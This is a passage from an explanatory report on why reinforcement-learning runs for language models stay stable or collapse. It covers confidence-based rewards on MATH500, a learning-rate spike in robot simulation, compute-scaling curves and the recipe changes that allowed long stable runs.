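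A gradual fall in entropy need not be a problem. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) saw entropy decline throughout their successful runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Two runs with different batch sizes (the number of answers used for each update) had almost the same entropy at every step, but the one with larger batches did much better on other tests.

### Runs that reward confidence

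Some researchers have tried RL that rewards the model for being confident, without checking its answers. This directly lowers entropy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tested three such rewards on mathematics problems. One of them, self-certainty, measures how far the model's token probabilities are from uniform. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 with this reward.

| Model | Before | 20 steps | 40 steps | 60 steps | 80 steps |
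|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

Two of the general-purpose base models improved for about 20 steps and then fell below their starting scores. The early gain for Qwen2.5-3B came from better formatting. Ignoring format, it gave 291 correct answers before training and 289 after 20 steps, but the number of badly formatted answers fell from 67 to 3. By step 40 it was down to 261 correct answers. (The paper's text gives 235, but this appears to be the number of wrong answers.)

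Performance probably declines because the model becomes overconfident in its first approach. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a check or a change of approach, became less common during training. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math may have avoided the problem because it already had extensive training in mathematics and needed to correct its approach less often.

The declines in the table are gradual and resemble the overoptimisation described in the previous section, since confidence is a poor substitute for correctness. But four of the 15 runs broke down abruptly and completely, with huge updates and a sudden drop in answer length. All four started from Qwen2.5-3B or its instruction-tuned version. By contrast, a reward based on the entropy of each token raised Qwen3-4B's MATH500 score from 59% to 79% after 80 steps. The same run's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 50% to 31%, but that is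 only about five questions.

### A single disturbance

A run that is going well can also fail after a single disturbance. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated two-legged robot, HalfCheetah, with several RL algorithms and briefly raised the learning rate partway through. All three of the algorithms PPO, SAC and TD3 had performed similarly before the spike. Afterwards, the performance of PPO, a widely used algorithm, collapsed and never recovered, while training with SAC and TD3 stayed stable.

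This shows that good performance doesn't guarantee a stable run, but it doesn't show that better performance makes a run more fragile. The group's own language-model tests used only GPT-2 models with up to 774 million weights. For larger models, the group relies on developers' reports of problems during pretraining. In one, Google's PaLM could not recover from a numerical fault, and its developers had to return to an earlier saved version. The run itself can't recover from such a failure, but developers who save the model regularly can restart from before the disturbance.

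The group also found that several internal measurements drifted together before a collapse. They identified this pattern only by looking back at finished runs, so they haven't shown that it can predict a failure in time to prevent it.

### Long RL runs that stay stable

RL can also continue for thousands of steps without breaking down. Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier project, ProRL, which trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks. The model made large gains and found solution strategies that the base model lacked. ProRL used a KL penalty, entropy controls and occasional model resets to keep training stable.

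Khatri and colleagues went much further, training a model with 8 billion weights for 7,400 steps, or 100,000 hours of GPU time. Accuracy on mathematics problems held back from training followed the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ).

C is the amount of computation, R₀ the starting accuracy and A the accuracy at which the curve levels off. C_mid is the amount of computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The group fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted that accuracy would level off at about 65%.

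For this run, C_mid was about 10,900 GPU-hours and B was 1.7. With these values, the formula gives 93% of the possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. Doubling the computation brought little improvement, but performance did not collapse. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a separate test, also kept improving.

Other runs may be too short to show this levelling off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a simpler formula, in which each doubling of computation adds the same amount, also fits well. Both formulas gave reliable forecasts for mathematics up to twice the computation used to fit them. Forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable because those runs were noisier.

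Khatri and colleagues found that a version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as more answers hit the length limit and were cut off. When 10–15% of answers were cut off, performance typically declined and didn't recover without intervention. Cut-off answers also leave fewer useful examples for each update. With the group's final recipe, fewer than 5% of the 8-billion-weight model's answers were cut off during most of training.

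Several changes made the longer runs possible:

- **Controlling length.** The system interrupts overlong reasoning with a phrase telling the model to give its final answer.
- **More precise arithmetic.** One program generates the answers and another trains the model, and small rounding differences make them disagree about token probabilities. More precise calculations in the final layer reduced this mismatch. In one comparison, they raised the predicted final accuracy from 52% to 61%.
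- **Capping the weight of updates.** The recipe limits the ratio between new and old probabilities for penalised tokens as well as rewarded ones. This closes the gap in GRPO's limits described above.
- **Larger batches.** These made progress slower at first but led to higher accuracy in the end.

Batch size also affected performance on separate benchmarks. With small batches, those scores stopped improving early, while accuracy on problems like those in training kept rising. Rising accuracy on familiar problems therefore doesn't guarantee that a run is still producing wider gains.

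### General and algorithm-specific failures

The stability limit on the learning rate comes from gradient descent itself, so overly large updates can destabilise many kinds of training. Progressive sensitivity may also be general, since it appeared both with random noise and with fine-tuning on several tasks. Springer and colleagues suspect it is universal, but they did not test whether RL after pretraining has the same effect. Loss of variety can affect any RL method that makes rewarded answers more likely, though how much variety is lost depends on the reward and the safeguards.

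The collapse in search agents arises more specifically from scoring whole answers relative to one another. Deng, Li and colleagues also saw it with GSPO, a close relative of GRPO. PPO was comparatively stable on the same kind of task, at least partly because it uses a separate network to estimate the value of intermediate steps. But PPO failed after the learning-rate spike in the robot simulation, so stability depends on the combination of algorithm, task and settings.

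None of these failures clearly requires narrow training. Overtraining followed pretraining on broad web text, and PaLM's breakdown also happened during pretraining. The search agents did train on a narrow task, but the group did not run the same algorithm on a broad mixture for comparison. Narrow training also does not always cause these failures, since Khatri and colleagues found steady gains when they trained on mathematics alone as well as when they combined it with code.
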